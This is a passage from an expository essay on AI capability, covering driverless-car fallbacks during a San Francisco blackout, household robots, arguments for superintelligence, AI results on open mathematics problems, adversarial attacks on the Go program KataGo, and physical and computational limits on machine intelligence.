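A self-driving car's software classifies what its cameras, lasers and radar detect and predicts how each object will move. If it can't classify an object confidently, or the object doesn't move as predicted, the car can become more cautious. The car also has fallback rules. For example, it treats an intersection with a dead traffic light as an all-way stop, and if it can't find a safe way to continue, it can pull over or stop. It can also send a question and its camera pictures to a remote worker, who answers or suggests a route while the car keeps driving itself.

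On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The fallback rule therefore worked in many cases, but cars sometimes sent requests to remote workers to confirm that it applied. They sent so many requests at once that the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

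Remote help works well as long as cars run into trouble at different times. In an invented example, 800 cars each send one question every four hours, and each answer takes a minute. Those 200 questions an hour keep three or four workers busy. If a power cut prompts 400 cars to ask in the same minute, even ten workers will need 40 minutes to answer them all.

A person who sees three dark traffic lights in a row will usually realise that the power is out and expect the fourth to be dark too. Waymo addressed the problem by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. In Chollet's terms, the improvement came from the developers' foresight rather than the cars' own ability to generalise. The change should help in the next power cut, but not necessarily in an emergency that nobody at Waymo has thought of.

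Waymo's cars have a much better safety record than human drivers. Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human crash rates in the same cities. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer in which a pedestrian was hurt. Waymo has an interest in this result, and the human baseline includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so an alert and sober driver would be harder to beat. The average is still the right comparison for a pedestrian, because those drivers are on the road too.

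Driverless cars can be safer than human drivers overall and still stall in strange situations that people would handle better. People have most of their crashes in ordinary conditions, through speed, alcohol or inattention, and a machine that never gets drunk or distracted can prevent many of these. Crash statistics also leave out cars that stop safely but block a fire engine.

Deaths are rare enough that a fleet must drive very far to show that it causes fewer of them than human drivers do. American drivers cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet had the same death rate r, its chance of driving m miles without a death would be about e^(−rm), which falls to 5% after about 250 million miles. A company that wanted to be 95% confident of beating the human rate would need to drive that far without a death, and farther if one occurred. The study covered 56.7 million miles, less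 than a quarter of that, so it was far better evidence about injuries than about deaths.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Housework combines the difficulties of research and driving. The instruction "Tidy the kitchen" doesn't specify where everything goes, no program can reliably confirm that the job is done, and some mistakes, such as breaking a glass, can't be undone. Homes also differ far more than roads do, because no equivalent of traffic law standardises features such as drawer handles.

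Some robots can work in homes they have never entered. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested a model called π0.5 on jobs such as putting dishes in a sink and clothes in a laundry basket. The company trained versions of the model on data from different numbers of homes and tested them in new ones. The version trained on about 100 homes did about as well as one that had also trained on data from the test homes. This is good evidence that variety in training can make up for not having seen a particular home. But the company gave partial credit for each step, so a good score doesn't mean that the robot usually finished the job, and the model was already familiar with the kinds of chores.

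Robot Utility Models, a slightly earlier project led from New York University, measured complete successes on five simple actions, including opening drawers and picking up paper bags. In unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects, the robots succeeded on 74.4% of first attempts. Adding a vision-language model, which checked pictures of the result and made the robot try again if it classified the action as failed, raised the success rate to 90%.

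If failures had been independent and the check perfect, a single retry would have raised the rate to about 93% (1 − 0.256² ≈ 0.934). The robots fell short of that, so they must have tended to repeat mistakes, or the model must have missed some of them. Checking and retrying still helped a great deal, because a drawer that stays shut is easy to recognise and does no harm. It would help much less with a job like carrying soup, where a retry can't undo a spill.

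Neither project ran the same tests on people, but few adults would fail to open as many as one unfamiliar drawer in ten. Of the activities considered here, people's lead was clearest in simple physical work in an unfamiliar room. Both projects are old by the standards of the field, and newer robots have probably narrowed the gap. To find out by how much, researchers would have to test the robots in homes their developers hadn't seen, on chores the robots hadn't practised, and count only finished jobs.

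## How machines could exceed human ability

Robots still fail to open drawers that almost any adult could, yet AI systems have proved theorems that no person had proved. Such uneven results alone can't show how capable machines could become. People who expect machines to surpass humans at nearly everything rely mostly on general arguments about brains, hardware and learning. Recent results in mathematics test some of the premises of those arguments.

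### Brains as an existence proof

AI Impacts (2022), a research project on the future of AI, sets out the basic argument in steps. In shortened form:

1. Human brains exist, so a physical system can have human-level intelligence.
2. We know of no reason to think that brains are near the limit of what is possible.
3. Machines would have some built-in advantages over brains.
4. Therefore, machines that perform substantially better than people are very likely to be physically possible.
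5. What is physically possible is usually feasible to build, unless something specific prevents it.
6. Therefore, people could very likely build such machines.

The existence of brains does not quite prove that a single machine could match the best people at every job, because no single brain does. If a brain can hold only enough expertise for one career, such a machine might have to be much larger than a brain. AI Impacts answers that the human population as a whole can do every job, so a collection of machines could too.

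Whether machines have room to exceed human ability depends on the task. People can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no machine could choose lunch from a menu much better than they do. But Go champions turned out to be far from perfect. AI Impacts says it has seen no careful accounting of which tasks are like Go. The essay *Plenty of Room Above Us* argues that the human level is an accident of evolution, which was limited by slow neurons and a skull that has to fit through the birth canal. Some thinkers believe that human minds can already understand anything that can be understood, but even then a machine might understand it sooner.

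Something can be physically possible without anyone being able to build it. The water at Niagara Falls was in some exact arrangement ten minutes ago, but no engineer could recreate it. AI Impacts thinks intelligence is different, presumably because builders don't need to copy a brain atom by atom. Current AI systems support this view, since they already do many of the tasks people do, even though their design is very different from the brain's.

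### What machines can do that brains cannot

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared the hardware of brains and computers. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres a second, while light, which computers can use to send signals, travels at 300 million, 2.5 million times as fast. At 200 firings a second, a brain that recognises something in half a second can have taken at most about 100 steps in a row. The brain compensates by doing a vast number of things at once, but a computer can also do many things at once while running each step faster.

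These ratios compare components, and a neuron does far more per firing than a processor's switch does per cycle. Today's language models typically produce tens or hundreds of tokens a second, while people speak two or three words a second, so the models' advantage in output speed is large but far less than ten millionfold.

Machines also aren't bound by the brain's limits on size and energy. A brain has to fit in a skull and run on about 20 watts, while a data centre can fill several warehouses and use millions of times as much power. The brain is much more efficient, but a machine's inefficiency doesn't limit what it can do if its owner can pay for the electricity. People can hold only about four unrelated items in mind at once, while several frontier models can take in a million tokens of text, though they don't use all of it equally well.

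Copying may matter more than speed. Training a surgeon takes well over a decade, and training a second one takes just as long. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a fast data-centre link of 100 gigabits a second can copy in under three minutes. Speech carries about 39 bits a second, so reading out the same file would take some 13,000 years. (Most of the file would be useless to a listener, but the comparison shows how narrow the channel between two people is.)

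Copies with the same parameters can also pool what they learn. If a thousand copies each practise a different job, a developer can combine the resulting parameter changes and apply them to every copy. Developers already split training across many processors in this way. They rarely do it with experience gained after release, because of the difficulties with continual learning.

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence:

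- *Speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, a year's thinking would take 53 minutes.
- *Collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing system across many fields.
- *Quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. People differ from chimpanzees in this way, since no amount of extra time would enable a chimpanzee to learn algebra.

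If a machine could match a person, faster hardware would probably give the speed form. The collective form requires copies that work well together, which isn't guaranteed. In First Proof's October round, MerLean combined two OpenAI models and solved fewer problems than one of them did alone. The quality form is the hardest to argue for, because listing better components doesn't show that a better kind of thinking exists.

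### Extending a method that works

The philosopher David Chalmers offered a different route in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He calls a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent person AI+, and one that exceeds that person by as much as the person exceeds a mouse AI++. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People will create human-level AI by an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems.
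2. They will then be able to extend that method, and doing so will produce AI+.
3. AI+ will be better than people at designing AI, so it can design a still more intelligent successor, which can do the same.
4. Therefore, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate halt prevents it, there will be AI++.

Some methods of producing human-level intelligence are not extendible. Parents produce it by having children, but nobody knows how to adjust that process to produce a mind far beyond the human range. Machine learning looks more promising, since larger models, more training and longer reasoning have all raised scores.

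David Thorstad, another philosopher, objects in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that improvement usually gets harder because researchers find the easy ideas first. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, and that one slow step can limit the speed of the whole process. If a tenth of the time in a research project is spent waiting for experiments that AI can't speed up, AI can make the project at most ten times as fast.

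How much AI could improve by designing its own successors depends on how quickly the gains shrink. Suppose ability were a single number and each generation designed a successor that was 10% better. After 25 generations, ability would have grown almost elevenfold (1.1²⁵ ≈ 10.8). If the gain halved each time, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, the total improvement would never exceed about 21%. If the gain shrank more slowly, to 10% divided by the generation number, ability would grow without limit but take more than 600 generations to double.

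Chalmers had considered diminishing returns and thought they were unlikely to matter early on. He pointed out that a modest difference in design ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone invents the computer or nothing important. Another reply is that the number of researchers could also grow. Transistor counts kept doubling for decades because companies hired more people, and copying an AI researcher would be much quicker than training a human one.

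Neither reply proves that self-improvement would accelerate, and Thorstad's evidence is a good reason to doubt confident predictions of an explosion. But he mainly disputes how fast growth would be. Slow progress can still take machines past the human level, and diminishing returns are no reason to expect progress to stop at that level.

### How a student can pass its teachers

Language models can do better than the people whose writing they learn from, for example by averaging out those people's errors. Suppose three advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With nine advisers, the figure is about 90%.

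However, voting lowers accuracy if the advisers are usually wrong. If three independent advisers are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed the effect in chess. They trained networks built like language models only on records of games by human players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300. Both networks reached a rating of about 1500 without search or practice games.

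The gain came from lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable choice. At a temperature of T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose that in a given position, half of the players find the best move, 30% make one blunder and 20% make another. At a temperature of 1, the network imitates them and plays the best move half the time. At 0.5, it squares the probabilities and plays the best move 66% of the time (0.25 ÷ 0.38). Close to zero, it almost always plays the best move. Few of the players would find the best move in every position, but they make different mistakes, so the network in effect takes a majority vote.

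Averaging players' moves works only when more players choose the good move than any single bad one. A network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them, probably because their games were less varied and they shared more of their remaining mistakes. Averaging also can't find a brilliant move that almost nobody in the data would consider.

A model can also surpass each of the people it learned from by combining what they know. No chemist has read all of tax law, but a model trained on the writing of both chemists and tax lawyers may use a method from one field in the other.

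### Search, self-play and verifiers

A program needs information beyond what its teachers provide to find moves they would miss. In games, it can get this information through search, because the rules let it try out moves and follow their consequences. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by examining up to 200 million positions a second, although it evaluated each position more crudely than he did.

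DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) combined search with learning and used no human games. It began by playing Go at random against itself. Its neural network took in a position and estimated how good each move was and who would win. Before each move, the program used the network to explore 1,600 continuations, which usually led it to a better move than the network's first guess. Training then adjusted the network to predict the move the search had chosen and the winner of the game. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated.

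After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a similar network to imitate human experts. That network was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within a day. Much of the self-taught program's strength came from search. A later version had a rating of 5,185, but its network alone, playing without looking ahead, was rated only 3,055.

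Training against a verifier applies a similar idea to problems without an opponent. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem and makes 64 independent attempts, it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. A verifier picks out the correct solution, and training then makes that kind of reasoning more probable, even if no person ever wrote it. The model has to solve a problem at least occasionally to learn from it this way.

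### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics offer a direct test, because the training data contains no complete solution to copy. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom chose conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person produced it. Models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with one attempt, $300 and 72 hours per conjecture.

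A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, which don't count towards the score, Astra solved three more. These are the results from all its attempts:

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
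| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. One such set is 1, 2, 4, 8, and another is 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction brought the largest number down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that this fraction can be as small as you like if n is large enough.

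The attempts together cost more than $220,000, and 63 problems remained unsolved. The test may understate the models' mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument and still fail to translate it into Lean. It is also a poor way to compare models with people, who score zero because Bloom chose only unsolved problems.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 problems had been solved by 29 October, including some by people and AI systems outside the benchmark. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

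### The status of OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results, including claims about many famous problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, so it reported results on very roughly one in ten.

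Mathematicians have checked only part of this work. In late November, the share of main results with a Lean version was still about 42%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had withdrawn the three within a day because a sign error invalidated one argument and two papers that relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious.

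Other checks fit that estimate. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI proof-checker, found a significant mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 of the most prominent groups of results and recorded a Lean version of the main result for 19, but did not run the code. None of the 722 manuscripts had been peer reviewed at that point.

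Even when a Lean proof works, a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question. OpenAI announced on 26 October that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics and features in one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists accepted the Lean proof in November, though they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects that the official problem excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless it comes with further results, which OpenAI hadn't supplied. OpenAI claimed that the proof answers half of the prize question, but if Woit is right, it doesn't, even if it contains no errors.

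It is also uncertain how the results were produced. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland told Scientific American such claims are unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the work. Earlier, in October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrongly said that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. It had only found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

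The Lean-verified results are nevertheless strong evidence that models can go beyond what anyone had written down, though weaker evidence of a superior kind of thinking. Xie's survey, which relied on AI readings of the papers, found many established methods applied in new settings but no new foundational theory. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If so, the model contributed something like the labour of many experts, which is closer to Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence than to his quality form.

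### How long machines took to cross the human range

*Plenty of Room Above Us* claims that the difference between Einstein and a "village idiot" is tiny compared with the difference between either of them and a mouse. This suggests that a machine which reached the bottom of the human range would soon pass the top. AI Impacts has separately estimated how long the crossing took in several tasks:

| Task | Start and end of the range | Time |
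|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to better than the champion | about 49 years |
| Go | beginner to better than the champion | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | beginner to professional | about 21 years |
| Naming objects in photographs | untrained to trained person | 3 years |

In the three games, machines took decades to progress from the level of a human novice to that of a world champion. In chess, those levels are about 2,000 rating points apart, so programs gained roughly 40 points a year. The range of human ability can be wide compared with a year's progress even if it is narrow compared with the gap between humans and mice.

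Newer systems have improved faster on some tests. On ARC-AGI-3, the best models went from near zero to probably above the average person in six months. But that is one new test, and the models built on earlier progress on similar tasks. The decades-long crossings in the table also include long periods when computers were much slower and funding was far lower, so they are a poor guide to how long the next crossing will take.

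### Whether machines need a verifier

Chess, Go and formal mathematics all have quick, reliable ways to check whether an attempt succeeded. Sceptics can reasonably argue that machines become superhuman only where such checks exist, and that most valuable work lacks them. Kirgis and colleagues' tests of AI agents on open-ended research support this view, because the agents programmed competently but misjudged what counted as good evidence.

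Supporters can answer that skills learned with a verifier may carry over to work without one. More than half of OpenAI's main results had no Lean version, yet Sutherland expects most of the release to be correct or fixable. That suggests a general ability to write sound proofs, although mathematics without Lean is similar to mathematics with it. A slow or imperfect verifier can also help, as experiments do in science. People have no perfect verifier for business or politics either, and must learn from the same sparse feedback.

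Slow feedback removes much of a machine's advantage, though. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games in three days, but no company can run millions of clinical trials. In fields with slow feedback, a machine would have to learn more from each result than people do, or predict results well enough to need fewer trials. The objection therefore gives good reason to expect uneven progress, but less reason to expect a permanent barrier.

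### Superhuman players with amateur mistakes

Even a strong verifier doesn't guarantee competence in every situation. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any person. Human amateurs could beat the new program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

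The attacker's best method was to lure KataGo into surrounding a small group of stones. KataGo's own stones then formed a ring, which the attacker slowly encircled from outside. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

KataGo had trained on millions of games against itself, but self-play covers only the positions that a program's own style produces. Large encircled rings were probably rare in those games, so a faulty rule about them lost it few games, just as "return the last number" works on sorted lists. A person who knows the basic rules of capture can see the danger in any shape.

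This is a serious objection to treating "superhuman" as a guarantee, but a weaker one to the claim that machines can exceed people, because KataGo still beats champions who play normally. People may have similar blind spots, but no opponent can play millions of games against one person to find them. Once developers knew about the strange positions, they could train Go programs on them. However, when researchers tested three defences in 2024, including repeated training against attackers and a different network design, newly trained attackers beat all three.

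## Limits set by physics, computation and missing information

KataGo's blind spot came from its training, and better training might remove it. Other limits would hold for any machine. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists more than a dozen theorems about such limits, though many concern how well people could predict or explain a machine rather than what the machine could do. Some limits on ability are so far above human performance that they hardly matter in practice, while others are barely above it.

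### Heat and energy

Ordinary computers lose information as they work. An AND gate takes in two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that losing a bit has a minimum cost. The basic laws of physics never turn two different states of the world into the same state, so the lost information has to go somewhere. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, it becomes heat. The minimum amount of heat is

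k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, erasing a bit therefore costs at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain's 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, would pay for at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimated how fast a computer would have to be to do what a brain does. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of two numbers) a second would be enough, given the right software. He thought there was less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. One of his methods, based on how neurons signal to each other, gave a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

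Dividing 7 × 10²¹ by 10¹⁵ doesn't show how far the brain is from Landauer's limit, because the first figure counts bit erasures and the second counts floating-point operations. The second is also Carlsmith's estimate of what a computer would need, not a count of events in the brain. A single floating-point operation passes through hundreds or thousands of gates, many of which lose information. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, 20 watts would be enough, at Landauer's limit, for 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, about 7,000 times Carlsmith's figure. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts. On the same assumption, it uses about 240,000 times as much energy as Landauer's limit requires.

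That limit applies only when a computer erases information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could carry out any computation in reversible steps, which erase no information and so have no minimum energy use. In practice, every computer makes errors, and correcting them produces heat.

### The fastest possible computer

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the most operations a one-kilogram computer could perform each second. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ ÷ 2E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. It can therefore perform at most 2E ÷ πħ operations a second. By Einstein's formula E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives a limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the energy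 among many processors doesn't change the total, because each one becomes proportionally slower.

Nobody could build this machine with known technology. All its matter would have to turn into energy, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Removing its errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the power output of the Sun. But Lloyd also estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter, storing one bit on each atomic nucleus, could perform about 10⁴⁰ simple bit operations a second. Even if one floating-point operation took 1,000 of these, such a computer would still be 10²² times as fast as the brain, by Carlsmith's estimate.

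The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a large machine can work together. This limit also leaves a lot of room, because light travels 375 kilometres in the time a fast nerve signal takes to cross 15 centimetres of brain.

### Memory, power and chips

Engineers may run into practical problems long before they reach these limits. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, the computer scientist Tim Dettmers (2025) argues that people who predict superintelligence treat computing as abstract and forget that data has to travel. Smaller transistors have made arithmetic far more efficient, but fetching numbers from memory has improved much less, because a larger memory is further from the processor. According to Dettmers, a company could easily make a chip capable of 10¹⁹ operations a second, but memory couldn't supply data fast enough.

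He thinks the performance of AI chips per dollar peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from improvements that can't go on for long, such as storing numbers in 16 bits, then 8, then 4. He also argues that steady progress in AI requires exponentially more computing. Better chips used to supply much of that increase, but now developers have to pay for it. In December 2025 he expected scaling to continue for one or two more years.

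Dan Fu, who works on chip software at Together AI, disagreed. According to the company's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' capacity, and that models answering users often use less than 10%. He added that the models of 2025 were trained on older chips, so the effects of the newest hardware were still to come. Together AI sells computing and has an interest in this view. Full use of the chips would make training at most five times as fast, which would only postpone the problem Dettmers describes. A reader of Dettmers's post objected that he had ignored analog chips, which could be far more efficient if they can be made to work at scale.

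Models improved a great deal in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3 and other tests. This doesn't refute Dettmers, because his two years aren't over and better software may explain much of the progress. A more serious problem for his argument is that chip scaling might end too late to keep machines below people. A cluster of 400,000 current chips, about the size of the largest planned for 2026, can perform 10²¹ operations a second, a million times Carlsmith's estimate for one brain. Dettmers's own estimate in 2015 was about 10²¹, which the cluster would only just match.

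### A perfect agent that nobody can build

Physical limits concern the amount of computing, which is not the same as intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined a measure of intelligence with a theoretical maximum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate.

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
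- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. No environment pays out more than 1 in total.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million.

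Suppose there were only two environments, with descriptions two and four bits long, which gives them weights of 1/4 and 1/16. An agent that earned 0.8 in the simple one and 0.2 in the complex one would score 0.2125. A specialist that earned nothing in the simple one and a perfect 1 in the complex one would score 0.0625. The chess program Deep Blue has a very low score for this reason.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people expect 10 to follow 2, 4, 6, 8, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then 58 for k = 5. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor. If shorter descriptions aren't more likely to be true of the real world, a high score might be of little use there.

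AIXI, an agent Hutter had designed earlier, has the highest possible score. It starts by treating each environment's weight as the probability that it is in that environment, and updates these probabilities after each observation. It then works out every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The score, Υ, is the expected reward under the same weights, so by definition no agent can do better.

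No computer can run AIXI, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate in every case. A search for the shortest program that describes an environment can't always rule out shorter candidates that are still running, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always tell whether another will ever finish. If one could, somebody could write a second program that used it to predict whether the second program would stop, and then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong. Even if the Kolmogorov complexity were known, working through every possible future would take far too long.

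A program can get closer and closer to an agent's true score if it has unlimited time. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) say this makes the definition hard to turn into a practical test. Nobody has measured where people fall on the scale, so we don't know how far below AIXI they are. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score much higher than some learning programs, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

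### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

Some philosophers have argued that uncomputability limits machines but not people. They rely on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a computer could follow to prove theorems. For any such system that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that in effect means "this system cannot prove G". If the system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, it can't prove G, so G is true.

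The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that this shows minds are not machines. He reasoned that any machine that proves theorems corresponds to a formal system with its own G, which a person can see is true but the machine can't prove. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument from 1989 onwards, and proposed that the brain uses physical processes that no computer could simulate. Few physicists or neuroscientists have accepted that proposal.

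The usual reply is that people don't know G is true unless they know the system is consistent. A machine can prove the weaker statement "if this system is consistent, then G is true" as well as a person can. Nobody could simply see whether a system as complicated as a human mind was consistent, and experts have been wrong about much simpler ones. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

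People seem to have similar gaps. For example, the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" is true, and everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it.

Penrose answered that individual mistakes don't matter because mathematicians can recognise and correct them. But AI systems can also find and correct mistakes, and they don't have to work within a single formal system. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their argument would only show that people can recognise some truths that a given machine can't prove. The machine could still be a better doctor or engineer than a person, since no known practical task depends on recognising those truths.

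### Problems too large to search

Other problems are solvable in principle but take too long. NP is a large class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list is one example. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the case. Most researchers believe that none exists, though nobody has proved it.

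If a program has to try every combination of n yes-or-no choices, each extra choice doubles the work, so faster hardware helps very little. Lloyd's ordinary-matter computer would do about 10²⁵ times as many operations a second as Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, but it could handle only 83 more choices in the same time, because 2⁸³ is about 10²⁵. 400 choices have more than 10¹²⁰ combinations. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, calculated that all the matter in the universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the universe began.

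But NP-hardness describes the worst cases, so a program may still solve the cases that come up in practice, or find a solution close to the best one. In 2006 researchers proved that they had found the shortest route through 85,900 points, a problem that came from chip manufacturing. There is also no evidence that people can solve the worst cases. Good programs already find delivery routes that are very close to the best ones, so a superintelligence would have little left to improve there.

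### Whether a machine can learn to behave like a person

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed to prove that creating human-like AI is computationally intractable. They concluded that AI systems built in the near future would be "at best decoys".

The argument concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect examples of situations and of how people behaved in them. She needs an efficient method of finding a program, below a certain size, that behaves appropriately in new situations at least slightly more often than chance. The proof that she can't have one uses another problem, which researchers already consider intractable. Given examples from some source, the solver has to decide whether some small program predicts the source perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than chance. If Dr Ingenia's method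 worked on every source, anybody could solve this problem by running her method and checking whether the program it found beat chance.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof requires her method to work on every source that an efficient program could generate. She only needs it to work on human behaviour, which is highly structured. Human chess moves, for example, obey the rules of chess. If you replace "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs", the same proof would show that machines can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, but neural networks learned to do that in 2012. A summary on Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website about language and literature, states the theorem more carefully, as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

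Guerzhoy shows that the proof fails, but he doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is possible. Somebody could try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. For example, people can encrypt messages, and a learner without the key can't predict the encrypted text. But a person without the key couldn't predict it either, so this would be a poor test of human-like ability.

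Even a correct proof would not settle whether machines could surpass people, because a machine can outperform people at a task without behaving like them, as AlphaGo Zero did at Go.

### Learning in every possible world

The no-free-lunch theorem seems to put an even stricter limit on learning. Suppose two switches control a lamp, and the lamp stays off when both switches are off and when either one is on alone. It could come on when both are on, or it could be broken. Both possibilities fit the observations, so if they are equally likely, any prediction has a 50% chance of being right. The theorem extends this to larger problems. Averaged over every possible rule, every learner does only as well as random guessing on cases it hasn't seen.

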